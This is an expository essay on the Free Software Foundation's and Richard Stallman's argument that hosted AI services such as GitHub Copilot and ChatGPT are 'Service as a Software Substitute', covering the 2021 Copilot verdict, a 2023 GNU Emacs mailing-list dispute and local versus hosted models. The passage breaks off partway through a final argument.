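# The Free Software Foundation's critique of AI services as Service as a Software Substitute

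## What Service as a Software Substitute means and how to test for it

Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS) means using someone else's server for computing that you could do by running your own copy of a program. The usual example is an online translator, where you send in English text and a program on a company's machine translates it into Spanish. Richard Stallman, the programmer who started the free software movement, introduced the term in 2013 for a practice he was already campaigning against. He argues that people who work this way lose control of their computing. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) has since applied the idea to AI services, including GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and the chatbot ChatGPT.

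In Hall's *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman* (2026), Stallman recalled that he announced the GNU Project, an effort to write a free operating system, in late 1983. He also founded the FSF, which marked its fortieth anniversary in 2025. That October, the Free Software Foundation (2025) announced that its board had elected Ian Kelling, a systems administrator on its staff, as president. Stallman keeps the title "Chief GNUisance" of the GNU Project.

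Stallman wrote most of the theory of SaaSS in essays published under his own name on GNU's website, though he usually writes "we". The FSF has also taken it up. In a January 2024 FSF mailing, Kelling defined SaaSS in nearly the same terms, added running a database to the examples, and wrote that the issue gets too little attention, partly because nonfree software is easier to explain.

### The four freedoms, and a gap in them

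The "free" in free software refers to freedom and not to price. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, numbers the freedoms from zero:

- freedom 0, to run the program as you wish, for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study the source code (the form in which programmers write it) and change it;
- freedom 2, to make and distribute exact copies;
- freedom 3, to make and distribute copies of your modified versions.

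Freedoms 0 and 1 give users individual control. Freedoms 2 and 3 let users control the program as a group, so someone who can't program can run a version that someone else has fixed. A program that lacks any of the four freedoms is nonfree, or proprietary.

Stallman objects to nonfree software because the developer, rather than the users, controls the program and through it controls the users. He calls this power unjust in itself, and his secondary concern is that it tempts developers to spy on users and restrict them. His main objection therefore applies even to developers who don't abuse this power, and by the same reasoning to server operators who don't abuse theirs.

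But the four freedoms apply to copies of a program. In Stallman's view, a person who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody; the mistreatment begins when users receive copies without the freedoms. So a company that only lets people use its program over a network, and never gives out copies, denies nobody any of the four. Stallman accepts this in *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, where he says that a service is an activity, so nobody can have a copy of it and calling it "free" or "nonfree" makes no sense. Any objection to the online translator therefore needs a separate argument.

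### From SaaS to SaaSS

Stallman made that argument in the Boston Review in 2010, using the industry's term, Software as a Service (SaaS). His "clear example" then was Google Docs. He also counted multiplayer games as SaaS, but allowed that players might well ignore the risk, since the worst an operator could do with the score was favour some players.

The industry's name was too broad. People also used it for communication services, which Stallman did not object to on this ground, and it didn't indicate what was wrong with the rest. On 18 June 2013 he replaced it with "Service as a Software Substitute" throughout the essay, which was by then on GNU's website. *www/philosophy who-does-that-server-really-serv* (2013), the automatic notice of the edit, gives his log entry as "Major rewrite". He also removed the games and made Google Docs a mixed case, because he had been wrong about how it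 worked. Stallman (2013) explained to a Debian mailing list that April that he had thought the server did the editing and had since learned that the user's machine did it. The rewrite also contained the criterion that computing counts as the user's own if a program on her machine could in principle do the job, even if she has no way of getting that program yet.

In January 2015, Stallman (2015) added a paragraph against the idea of an "open software" service, one whose operator runs free software on the server. The 2010 essay already contained the underlying point that free programs on a server give freedom to the operator, who can study and change them, but not to the people who send in their texts and photos.

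This is also why GNU's own licence for server software doesn't solve the problem. Under the ordinary GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who releases a modified program must release it under the same licence, but running a modified program on a server doesn't count as releasing it. The GNU Affero GPL adds that anyone who lets other people use a modified version over a network must also let them download its source code. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* says the purpose is to let developers get improvements back, and that the licence "does not address" SaaSS. Users who have the source still don't control what runs on the server, and they don't know what other software there may be handling their data. The GNU Project doesn't see how any licence could do better, because it would be hard to write a legal condition that separates SaaSS from other uses, and even then no requirement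 could correct the wrong.

Some free software advocates think this understates the licence's value. Wolf (2015), on the LibrePlanet discussion list, argued that the published source brings transparency and accountability because it has to match the running version, though this is hard to enforce. In *A Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS) is unjust like proprietary software*, the abstract of a 2023 conference talk, Kelling calls published code "a huge mitigation" but still tells users to avoid such services. Both are right that it is better to be able to read the code, but reading it doesn't let users change what the server does, which is what Stallman is asking for.

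### The test

The current version of Stallman's essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* has a fuller test than the 2013 version. The test is a thought experiment about a single activity, which may be only one of the things a website offers. Suppose you had free programs for every part of the activity, whatever data it needs, and computers of whatever speed and capacity. Could you then do the whole activity inside those computers, without communicating with anyone else's?

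If you could, nobody else is "inherently involved" and the computing is your own, so doing it on a server that someone else controls is SaaSS. If you couldn't, the question of SaaSS doesn't arise, though the service may be objectionable for other reasons. It is SaaSS whether you use the server for convenience or because you can't obtain the free program or the computer you would need. The size or cost of a program therefore never excuses the service that runs it.

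Translation fails the test because you could translate the text at home with the right program, so the service is a substitute for that program. Modifying a photo on Instagram fails too, but posting the photo there doesn't, because publishing is a way of communicating with other people. Shopping passes, since you need a store to buy something, whatever hardware you own. Editing Wikipedia passes because you are taking part in Wikipedia's computing, on servers that Wikipedia controls.

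Stallman counts a rented server as under your control if you choose the software on it, whoever owns the hardware. Your data is less secure there than at home, but he treats that as a separate matter.

Web search is harder to classify under this test. Stallman exempts it because you are looking through a collection of data that you didn't provide, so it isn't your own computing "in the usual sense". Yet the thought experiment grants you whatever data you might need. Taken literally, that would include a copy of the search engine's index, which you could search alone with a big enough computer. The exemption therefore has to rest on a second condition for SaaSS, that you supply the data. Stallman states this condition when he tells readers not to use someone else's server for their own computing "on data provided by you". It also explains why he does count it as SaaSS when a site's owner has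 Google search the site's own pages for visitors, since the owner supplied those pages. He doesn't explain how the two conditions fit together, and the answer matters for any service whose value lies mostly in data that the operator gathered.

### Why Stallman ranks it below nonfree software

Users of a nonfree program typically have the executable file, the version that the computer runs, but not the source code, so it is hard for them to find out what the program does or to change it. With SaaSS they don't have even the executable, which is on someone else's machine. Stallman concludes that it is then impossible for them to find out what the program does or to change it.

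Stallman then compares SaaSS with two malicious features of some nonfree programs, spyware and universal back doors. Spyware uses hidden code to send a user's data to somebody else. A SaaSS operator gets the data without hidden code, because users must send it to have their computing done. A universal back door lets a company remotely change the software on a user's machine without asking; Stallman's examples include Windows and nearly all mobile phones. A SaaSS operator can likewise change the program on its server at any time. Stallman grants that the operator should be able to do this, since it owns the computer, but the effect on the user is the same as with a back door, because somebody else can silently change how her computing is done.

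Stallman therefore calls SaaSS "equivalent to running proprietary software with spyware and a universal back door". This compares SaaSS to a bad kind of nonfree program. A program that runs offline and never updates itself has neither feature, so it differs from SaaSS much more than a program that sends data to its developer and updates itself does. Elsewhere, Stallman simply calls SaaSS and nonfree software "two paths to the same bad place". The equivalence describes what an operator is able to do, and isn't evidence that any particular operator reads or misuses the data users send.

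Stallman says that homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, might some day make possible services that can't decrypt some of the data users send them. That would limit snooping, which he considers only one of the secondary injustices. His main objection would remain, because the operator would still decide which program does the work.

Stallman also makes a financial argument for readers unpersuaded by the others. SaaSS sites commonly charge by the month, and one usually can't replace another, so an operator can gradually raise the price for people who have come to depend on its site. This argument applies only where switching is hard, and Stallman considers the financial cost less important than the loss of freedom.

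### The client is a separate matter

Using a service also requires a client, the program on the user's own machine that connects to the server. On the web, the client is often JavaScript that a page loads into the browser, frequently without the user noticing. A nonfree client wrongs the user as any nonfree program does, but Stallman calls this issue "logically separate" from the service. The copyright holder can fix a nonfree client by releasing its source code under a free licence, but this doesn't fix SaaSS, which the user can only escape by running a free program instead of using the service.

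Stallman judges different uses of Google Docs separately. Editing a document in the browser means running a large nonfree JavaScript program, which he calls unjust but not SaaSS. He admits he doesn't know how much of the editing happens on the server, but he thinks he can condemn it anyway, since the user suffers similar harm whether the work is done there or in the browser. Using a free editor and only uploading and downloading the files through Google's programming interface isn't SaaSS, because Google Docs then serves as a repository, though the user still hands work to a company and depends on that company to get it back. Having Google convert a file to another format is SaaSS, because a program on the user's own computer could do it.

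That admission gives some support to an older complaint. In *What's the difference?*, khim (2009), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, called the split between client code and server code "Just Wrong", because the JavaScript is really part of the server's program and developers can move pieces between them with a few clicks. Another reader, pjm (2009), commenting on the same article, wrote that being able to change the client is worth having even if you can't change the server. That seems fair, and it partly answers khim's complaint, because although an operator can move code between the server and the client at will, at any given moment some of it is on the user's machine, where a free licence would help her.

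The FSF also objects to a service's nonfree client software when the service is not SaaSS. When it joined the social network Bluesky in 2026, it declined to recommend that others join. *Surprise! Free Software Foundation Does Bluesky* (Hall, 2026) quotes the FSF's Eko K. A. Owen explaining that signing up requires loading nonfree JavaScript. Posting short messages to the public is communication, so it is not SaaSS.

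### Doesn't every server compute for its visitors?

The blogger Gromnitsky, in *RMS & SaaS*, finds the distinction comic. He points out that any working internet server computes for its visitors, if only by parsing their requests. A blog does computing for its users when it strips a malicious script from a comment, and so does a photo host when it makes a thumbnail of a large picture. He asks whether this makes them SaaSS.

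The "inherently involved" criterion can mostly handle these cases, because it applies to activities, not processor cycles. Without a second party there would be no request to parse. Commenting on another person's blog requires the blog, and the script filter protects its other readers rather than doing a job for the commenter. Thumbnails are a closer case, because the same operation on the same server can be SaaSS or not, depending on the user's purpose. A host that shrinks a picture in order to display it is publishing the picture. Someone who uploads a picture only to get the smaller file back is using SaaSS, because they could do that job at home with GIMP, a free image editor.

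That still leaves open how much computing may accompany communication. In 2010 Stallman excused computing that was the user's own only "in a trivial sense", along with minor editing of a message before sending it. The 2013 rewrite dropped both exceptions. On a GNU mailing list in June 2021, Stallman (2021) restored something like them, writing that small ancillary jobs, such as working out whom to notify about a code change, belong to the communication. Kelling's talk similarly distinguished the "primary purpose" of using a service from the "incidental computing" that comes with it, and Kelling conceded that the line is not always black and white. A backup service, for example, has to sort your files to list them, and you could do that sorting yourself, but you use the service to back up the files. Allowing incidental computing is sensible enough, but it adds to the thought experiment, which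 has no lower limit on the size of the computing.

The objection is strongest when applied to groups. Stallman ruled that a server doing continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code after each change, isn't SaaSS when it serves GNU projects but would be for individuals' non-GNU projects. Gromnitsky mocks this ruling, taking it to mean that computing is fine in a good cause. The ruling is based on whose computing it is, as in the Wikipedia case. But in another message of June 2021, Stallman (2021) agreed that continuous integration isn't SaaSS if the user's own script fully controls it, which would seem to exempt many of those individuals too.

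The 2021 discussion was about forges, the sites where programmers store code and work on it together. GNU volunteers were grading them on ethical criteria. bill-auger (2021) argued that every forge on the list was, strictly speaking, SaaSS, because a project could host its own, and that the volunteers were therefore recommending SaaSS. Pei (2021) replied that the test is the function, and that code review and forums are communication no matter who runs the server. Stallman mostly sided with Pei, adding that when a project operates the forge, the project is the user and there is no SaaSS. bill-auger answered that no forge on the list was run by the project using it, except possibly GNU's own. Stallman's essay doesn't settle the point, since he writes of computing by groups that "we have not clarified the boundaries for all sorts of situations".

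## GitHub Copilot: the 2021 verdict and its two grounds

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, is the best known of these forges. On 29 June 2021, while the GNU volunteers were still arguing, it launched a technical preview of Copilot. GitHub (2021) described it as an "AI pair programmer" that suggests whole lines or entire functions as the user types. The suggestions came from Codex, a model that OpenAI had built on GPT-3, its large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to produce text or code in reply to a prompt. GitHub said Codex wrote code significantly better than GPT-3, partly because its training data included much more public source code.

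### How Copilot worked at launch

The user installed an extension, or add-on, in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. According to ITPro's *GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that helps devs*, the extension sent comments and code to the Copilot service, which used Codex to produce a suggestion. Codex stayed on the servers, and the suggestion came back to the editor, where the user accepted or dismissed it.

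GitHub's *Additional telemetry*, the August 2021 terms for the Copilot preview, described what data left the user's machine. Copilot needed the contents of the file the user was editing and potentially of other files in the same workspace. The extension also reported which suggestions the user accepted and linked these reports to the user's GitHub account. GitHub shared snippets of the files with OpenAI to diagnose problems and improve suggestions, but it promised not to use anyone's private code as input when suggesting code to others. The October version of the terms named both Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that received usage data, and required users to accept the data collection before joining the waiting list.

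### The July statement

The FSF gave its verdict on 28 July, when Donald Robertson, its licensing and compliance manager, wrote that Copilot was "unacceptable and unjust, from our perspective". Robertson (2021) gave two grounds in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*: Copilot required nonfree software on the user's machine, namely "Visual Studio, or parts of Visual Studio Code", and it was SaaSS. He called these "settled questions" and spent the rest of the post on matters the FSF considered open, chiefly copyright.

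Two people had already reached the second conclusion, speaking for themselves. On 15 July, Kelling, the FSF's future president, called Copilot SaaSS in an LWN comment in *GitHub is my copilot* (IanKelling, 2021). The next day, Stallman (2021) applied the same reasoning to GPT-3 in *Help building Pen.el (GPT for emacs)*. He wrote that sending it questions on Microsoft's server would be SaaSS, "an injustice similar to nonfree software".

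### An editor with public source code and a nonfree licence

Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment, is proprietary. VS Code is harder to classify because Microsoft develops nearly all of its source code in a public repository called Code - OSS, under the MIT licence. This free licence lets people reuse the code in products released under other terms, which the GPL would forbid.

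Microsoft itself uses that permission. According to VS Code's *Visual Studio Code FAQ*, it adds its own material to Code - OSS and releases the result, Visual Studio Code, under "a traditional Microsoft product license". The additions include icons, the connection to the online extension marketplace, and small parts of the remote-development feature. They make up a very small share of the code, but Microsoft accepts that because of them, it is more accurate to say the product is "built" on open source than that it "is" open source. In an explanation that Visual Studio Magazine (2019) reprinted, Microsoft compared this to Google building Chrome on Chromium, and pointed out that people can instead build their own editor from the repository under the MIT licence.

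So the finished product is nonfree, but a user can get a free editor by compiling Code - OSS. Using Copilot in that editor would still have meant running nonfree software, because the Copilot extension was also closed source. Robertson named only the editors, although the extension is the clearer example. In either case, Microsoft could remove this ground for objection by changing licences.

### Why code completion fails the test and code hosting passes

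A programmer who has written half a function could get the rest without contacting anyone if she had Codex, free software to run it and a powerful enough computer. The task doesn't inherently involve anyone else, so the computing is her own, and having GitHub do it is SaaSS.

When GNOME, a free desktop project, set up a copy of its code on GitHub, Stallman (2013) wrote in *Announcing GNOME's official GitHub mirror* that a service is SaaSS if it is equivalent to calling a library (ready-made code that other programs use) on your own computer. Code completion fits this description well, since it takes in text and returns more text. Most of what GitHub otherwise does doesn't fit, because publishing code and receiving other people's changes are communication, which no library on your own machine could do for you. By this test, GitHub's hosting service is not SaaSS, but its assistant is. The FSF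 still advises against hosting free software on GitHub, and Robertson's post repeats that advice.

Stallman added in the same message that he saw no need to refuse to ride the subway just because its computers run Windows. By the same reasoning, the SaaSS charge against Copilot did not depend on Codex being proprietary. If OpenAI had released Codex as free software, users could have run it themselves, but using it through GitHub would still have been SaaSS.

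GitHub's terms also give some support to Stallman's comparison of SaaSS with spyware. The user had to rely on GitHub's promise about how it would use her files, and she could not check whether GitHub kept it.

### Is Copilot a kind of search engine?

Copilot depends on a huge collection of code that the user didn't supply, so perhaps Stallman's exemption for looking through a search engine's collection should cover it too. GitHub invited the comparison at launch by advertising Copilot as a way to explore without having to "tediously tailor a search for answers on the internet". Matthew Butterick, whose campaign against Copilot is discussed in Weinberg (2022), also treated it as effectively a search engine for open-source code, but he was arguing about copyright. Robertson's post doesn't consider the comparison, so readers have to infer an answer from Stallman's essay.

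The exemption doesn't seem to cover Copilot. A Copilot user sends in her own unfinished work and gets back text that continues it, rather than looking through existing material, and she usually doesn't learn whose code the text resembles. Her file is "data provided by you" in Stallman's sense, and the completion is a job done on that file.

Online translation is an even better reason to reject the analogy. Modern translation programs also learn from a great deal of text that their users never supplied. If the origin of the training data were enough to keep a service from being SaaSS, online translation wouldn't be SaaSS either, yet it is Stallman's clearest example.

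Copilot sometimes returns existing code, much as a search engine would. Later in the Emacs discussion, Stallman (2021) placed its behaviour on a spectrum between re-expressing ideas and copying, and expected that in many cases it copied nothing copyrightable. GitHub estimated that about 0.1% of suggestions might contain verbatim snippets of the training code. Rothchild and Rothchild, in *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, point out that this figure excludes near-copies and some copying that GitHub considered unimportant. Still, most suggestions seem to be new compositions, and Techdirt's *If GitHub Copilot Is A Copyright Problem, Perhaps The Problem Is Copyright* describes typical answers as a synthesis of many repositories.

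*Interpreting docstrings without using common sense* (Abramson and Emami, 2021) describes API Usage Examples, a lesser-known Microsoft product that finds real code online that uses the same library as the programmer and links to where it came from. By Stallman's reasoning, this tool is a real search engine and would not count as Service as a Software Substitute, because the programmer is examining other people's published code.

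The hardest case for the SaaSS verdict is a general question. Suppose someone asks Copilot in a one-line comment how to parse a list. Under the thought experiment, this is still her own computing, since she could ask a model at home. But her own file contributes little, so she provides hardly more data than she would to a search engine, and Stallman's condition about data doesn't separate the two very well. The difference has to be in the output, which in Copilot's case is text that a program has composed for her.

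### The cost of retraining

A reader called pabs replied to Kelling's comment on LWN with a practical objection. Even if GitHub made all of Copilot free software, pabs wrote, an ordinary user couldn't retrain the model from scratch and use it to write code. That would take disk space for all the training code, servers and graphics processors to train on, and probably a lot of computing just to run the result. Other large technology companies could afford it and could then provide a second service.

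Another reader, immibis, asked what would happen if users had the model GitHub's side had already trained. immibis believed the largest version of GPT-3 took up between 250 gigabytes and a terabyte, which would be hard to fit in memory but "not *impossible*" to run. pabs replied that they had neither a computer that could run it nor the money to buy one.

None of this affects whether Copilot is SaaSS, because the thought experiment assumes the user has any computer she might need. A second company's version would be SaaSS too, and competition might only make it cheaper. For people who have no free program to use, Stallman advises doing without and giving time or money to develop one. pabs's objection is about this remedy, since telling people to run their own copy doesn't help those who can't afford to.

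But the remedy is less demanding than pabs suggested. Writing code with a model only requires running it, which takes far less computing than training it. The user also doesn't have to own the hardware, because Stallman treats a rented server as hers if she chooses its software. A group could also share the rent.

Retraining matters more for freedom 1, the freedom to change a program. Someone who can run a model but can't afford to retrain it decides when it runs and who sees her data, but has less power over what it does. She might be able to change it more cheaply by training it further on new examples. Whether that is enough depends on what a model's equivalent of source code is, one of the questions the FSF left open in 2021.

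### What the white papers said about remote services

Robertson's post invited papers of up to 3,000 words and offered $500 for each one the FSF published. It listed nine questions of particular interest, none about SaaSS. Most were about copyright, including whether training on public code is fair use (an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission) and whether Copilot's output could violate the GPL. Another was whether a trained model is like a compiled program or like source code that users can modify by further training.

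The Free Software Foundation received 22 papers and chose five through anonymous review. It published them on 24 February 2022, warning that it might not agree with them, and again called Copilot SaaSS in the announcement. Rothchild and Rothchild concluded in one paper that Copilot probably doesn't infringe copyright, whereas Fitzpatrick concluded in another, *On the Nature of AI Code Copilots*, that it does. Fitzpatrick also argued that a model is closer to source code than to a compiled program, partly because it remains the same model after further training.

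Abramson and Emami came closest to discussing dependence on a remote service. They complained that OpenAI was hiding GPT-3 "behind an API wall", so outsiders could send requests to the model but couldn't examine it. They thought this made science slower and poorer, a different complaint from Stallman's about users' control. They expected better programming assistants to come from smaller, freely available models. As evidence, they reported that one of these had beaten GPT-3's published score on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, when neither had extra training for the task. But they needed a public supercomputing facility to get their results, which lends some support to pabs's argument. Their forecast also now looks wrong, since much larger models of GPT's kind went on to dominate programming.

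The other papers have less on the subject. Rothchild and Rothchild end by mentioning the dangers of hosting code with a third party that developers can't control, but hosting is the part of GitHub's business that doesn't count as SaaSS. Seddon, in *Copilot, Copying, Commons, Community, Culture*, objects to GitHub as a middleman that profits from what programmers meant as a gift to everyone. Kuhn, in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, imagines a worldwide archive of models that anyone could reproduce, copy and train further. With their own copies, people could avoid a service like Copilot. But Kuhn's paper is mainly about how to defend copyleft, the rule in licences such as the GPL that modified versions must stay free.

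### What Microsoft has changed since 2021

GitHub soon stopped tying Copilot to Microsoft's editors. Its August 2021 terms named VS Code, but the October terms refer to an "extension/plugin" for a programming environment in general. Using Copilot from a free editor answers Robertson's objection as he worded it, though a nonfree plugin would still be a nonfree client.

Microsoft then began to free the client. On 30 June 2025, the VS Code team announced in *Open Source AI Editor* that it had released Copilot Chat, the extension for conversing with a model, under the MIT licence. People can now read its code to see what context it sends to the model, how it words the prompts and what usage data it collects. The original Copilot extension, which provides inline completions, was still closed, and the team planned to move its functions into Copilot Chat over the following months.

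These releases weaken the objection to the client but not the SaaSS objection. A programmer can change the free extension to send less data, which gives her more control over her own machine.

The SaaSS objection does not apply to chat with a local model, although the model may still be nonfree by the FSF's criteria for machine learning. In March 2025, VS Code gained a "bring your own key" option, which lets people chat with models from other providers through their own accounts (VS Code, 2025). Choosing another company's hosted model only replaces one server operator with another, but the option also covers Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer.

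Microsoft made local use of Copilot easier in 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026), the command-line version gained an offline mode in April that sends nothing to GitHub's servers and, with a local model, needs no outside connection. In May, VS Code stopped requiring people to sign in to GitHub before using their own models (*Visual Studio Code 1.122*). However, GitHub's *Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available* (2026), from April, specifies that the option to use one's own models "does not apply to code completions". People could therefore use their own models for chat, but still not for code completion, the feature that the FSF condemned in 2021.

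Cost also remains a problem. The developer and blogger elbruno (2026) tried local models on an ordinary processor without a graphics card and found them slow and useful mostly for questions and tiny tasks. immibis was right that people would be able to run their own models, but on modest hardware they get much less than from the hosted service.

Copilot can now also supply its own local model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash. According to VS Code's documentation, the model runs on the user's device, but she must sign in to GitHub to use it, and Copilot manages it for her. An automatic setting can send suitable requests to the local model and fall back on a hosted one for others. Requests that stay on her machine pass the SaaSS test and the rest fail, so two requests in the same session can get different verdicts.

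## Language models in GNU Emacs: the 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT is SaaSS

Two years after the FSF's verdict on Copilot, GNU developers had to decide how their own software should treat hosted models. People extend GNU Emacs, the GNU Project's text editor, by installing packages. On 7 August 2023, Hyatt (2023), in *[NonGNU ELPA] New package*, offered the Emacs developers a package called llm.

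The llm package is a library that other packages call, so users rarely deal with it directly. Many Emacs packages had begun to use LLMs, and each needed separate code for each company's service. With llm, package developers write for one common interface and users choose the model. The first version worked with OpenAI and Google's Vertex service. Hyatt planned to add Llama 2 next, which people can run on their own computers.

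Hyatt suggested putting llm in NonGNU ELPA, a package archive whose contributors don't need to sign copyright papers with the FSF. Stallman pointed out that Emacs and the packages in GNU ELPA, the official archive, are not allowed to depend on anything in NonGNU ELPA. A library meant for other packages to use therefore belonged in GNU ELPA. This made the decision more consequential, because packages in GNU ELPA count as part of Emacs.

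### Why Stallman allowed code for models he called unjust

Stallman also wrote that all LLMs were unjust, for one of two reasons. The developer had either released the model under a licence that denies freedom 0 (the freedom to run it for any purpose) or had not released it and offered it only as SaaSS.

Stallman's "all" was too strong even then. Daniel Fleischer, another participant in Hyatt's thread, pointed to MPT-7B, a language model under the Apache 2 free software licence, and later to XGen and Falcon. Stallman said he hadn't seen MPT-7B before and that it might be an exception. By the end of the month he wrote only that free trained networks were "unusual". The correction affects his first reason but not his second, because a model that people can use only through a company's server is SaaSS whatever licences other models carry.

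Stallman still didn't want to keep the code out of Emacs. Under a rule he attributed to the GNU coding standards, Emacs may include code for working with a nonfree program that is much better known than Emacs. If the program is less well known, Emacs should not mention it at all. He gave Windows and Android as examples of what the rule permits, and he recalled no rule against features that connect to servers whose code is unreleased. The rule seems to assume that Emacs can't give a famous product any publicity it doesn't already have. Oddly, this favours the largest operators. ChatGPT easily qualifies, but Stallman thought Emacs should probably leave out support for obscure models.

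In return, Stallman asked that commands made specifically for these models show every user a warning they would notice, explaining how the models mistreat them. He first proposed showing it once a day. When Hyatt objected, Stallman suggested showing it the first, second, fifth and tenth time someone used a given model, and every tenth time after that.

### Hyatt's alternative

Hyatt agreed that the request fitted the GNU standards, but he thought any such message would annoy people and put other developers off using the library. He proposed contributing only the common interface, with no mention of any company or model. The code for OpenAI and other providers would go in archives outside GNU, without warnings. If a sufficiently free model became available, GNU ELPA could add support for it. He argued that the interface's flexibility was probably the only good protection against relying too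 much on hosted models.

The proposal would have kept every objectionable service out of the GNU package. Stallman rejected it because people would then reach the same services through other code and learn nothing about what was wrong with them. He wanted to use Emacs to teach a point that he thought the "media hysteria" over AI had missed, and he said the outside packages ought to carry warnings too. He considered convenience relevant but superficial compared with the purpose of the GNU system.

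Hyatt also had a technical objection. Some requests run in the background, and a library has no information about what the user is looking at, so a window opening suddenly could disrupt the program that called the library. He would have preferred to put the criticism in documentation or code comments, but he ended up using Emacs's ordinary warning mechanism, which opens a window that the user can suppress. Stallman called this a good approach.

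Hyatt and Stallman also looked for precedents. Hyatt found a package that fetches weather reports, and Stallman said that servers publishing data of public interest normally aren't SaaSS, because the computing they do isn't specifically the user's. Hyatt also found that Emacs supported Oracle's nonfree database, with no warning beyond a line in the help text asking users to consider free alternatives. Stallman thought that sounded like SaaSS and might need a warning too. That seems hasty, since Hyatt had just explained that Emacs connects to Oracle through a program on the user's own machine. A nonfree program there falls under Stallman's separate objection to nonfree software.

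### The wording of the warning

Hyatt drafted a warning that the named service's "API is not free software, and your freedom to use it is restricted", with a link to the operator's terms of service. Stallman (2023) liked the basic approach but asked exactly which models should trigger the warning, and whether the link would help "bad guys publicize their demands". Hyatt answered that a model would not trigger the warning if it was free and had no restrictions on use. He wanted to keep the link because people warned about restrictions should be able to read them.

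Jim Porter, another participant, thought the developers could simply go by the model's licence. If the model was available under a free licence for people to run themselves, he saw no need to warn those who used it on someone else's server, even if their own computers weren't powerful enough to run it. Porter also said he knew of no official FSF position on LLMs and would have liked one before anybody published code. The FSF had condemned Copilot, but the guidance in this thread came from Stallman.

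Stallman rejected Porter's criterion. He considered a downloaded model free if both the trained network and the engine, the program that runs it, were free. He called a model on a server "a different issue entirely" and considered it always SaaSS, so he wanted a warning for anything a user contacted over the internet. He drafted a new warning that the model did users' computing on a machine whose operation they couldn't control. In it he named SaaSS, linked to his essay and called the terms of service a second injustice. He suggested linking to the company's front page instead of the terms.

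Stallman's text fits his theory much better than Hyatt's draft does. He had already argued that calling a service free or nonfree makes no sense, and the draft did roughly that. A reader could also wrongly infer from the draft that the problem would go away if OpenAI released its software under a free licence. Hyatt didn't take up the new wording in the rest of the thread.

### Models too large for the user's computer

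Ihor Radchenko, who works on Org mode, an Emacs package for notes and planning, disagreed that hosted LLMs are always SaaSS. He wrote that some models needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory, which not every PC could handle, even if the engine and the trained network were both free. He quoted the passage in Stallman's essay that supposes you have whatever computers you need, which is false for many people. Radchenko concluded that for them a hosted LLM would be ordinary SaaS if the model was free and anyone who bought the hardware could run it.

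Stallman (2023) accepted that there might be no practical way to run a certain model except as SaaSS, which he called unfortunate, but he said this didn't remove the injustice. People who used the service anyway would be responsible for that choice. GNU wouldn't try to stop them, but it should make sure they knew about the injustice. In a longer version of the same reply, he said that Radchenko had misunderstood the quoted passage, which is part of a thought experiment that doesn't consider whether ordinary users could get such a computer. He promised to look at making the page clearer.

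Stallman is right about his own test, and Radchenko's reading would also have strange results. Sending the same request to the same server would be SaaSS for someone with a powerful workstation but acceptable for someone with a laptop, and it would become wrong for the laptop owner if she bought a powerful enough computer.

The reply doesn't help the neighbour run the model, though. A few days later Radchenko himself mentioned renting a server, which Stallman allows. Radchenko added that some companies rent out servers with free software already set up, but that their customers get less control than with full access to the machine.

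### How far local models trail hosted ones

The hardware objection fails as an argument about what counts as SaaSS, but hardware still determines how much people give up if they follow Stallman's advice. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are now only months behind the best hosted ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies with proprietary models may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

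Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at a little over four months in September. Mozilla estimated that only the hosted models could do tasks of about eight to twelve hours, while either kind could do shorter ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

But hardly anyone can run the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, puts its files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, and rules out running it on a single consumer graphics card. Even the smaller figure is more than twenty times the 64 gigabytes that worried Radchenko. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be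 Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a new class of PCs made for local models. The best versions have 128 gigabytes, and the compressed Kimi would need about eleven times that. Kimi also isn't clearly a free model, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a custom licence.

The more useful comparison is with models that fit on hardware people can buy. Mozilla found that the best models that run on one server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, and the best that run on one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported its 2025 finding that the best open models for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A copy of Epoch's fuller analysis on Longterm Wiki gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 5090,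 a gaming card then costing under $2,500, which could run models equal to the best of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch warned that the real gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

If those results are roughly right, a gaming graphics card could by 2025 run a better model than any Stallman and Radchenko were arguing about in 2023. The objection has therefore weakened for anyone content with a model as capable as last year's and a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, but it has strengthened for anyone who wants the best model available, since even the best open-weight model now needs far more than a home computer. Cost is a problem for professionals too. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other.

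### Do ChatGPT's users collaborate with OpenAI?

On 6 September Radchenko moved the discussion to a list for side topics and tried another argument, which he called "rather theoretical". Stallman's essay exempts work on a joint project's servers, such as editing Wikipedia. OpenAI can use people's conversations with ChatGPT to train the model further. Radchenko (2023) argued in *Is ChatGTP SaaSS?* that users therefore help edit the model's weights (its trained parameters), and that using ChatGPT is a little like editing Wikipedia.

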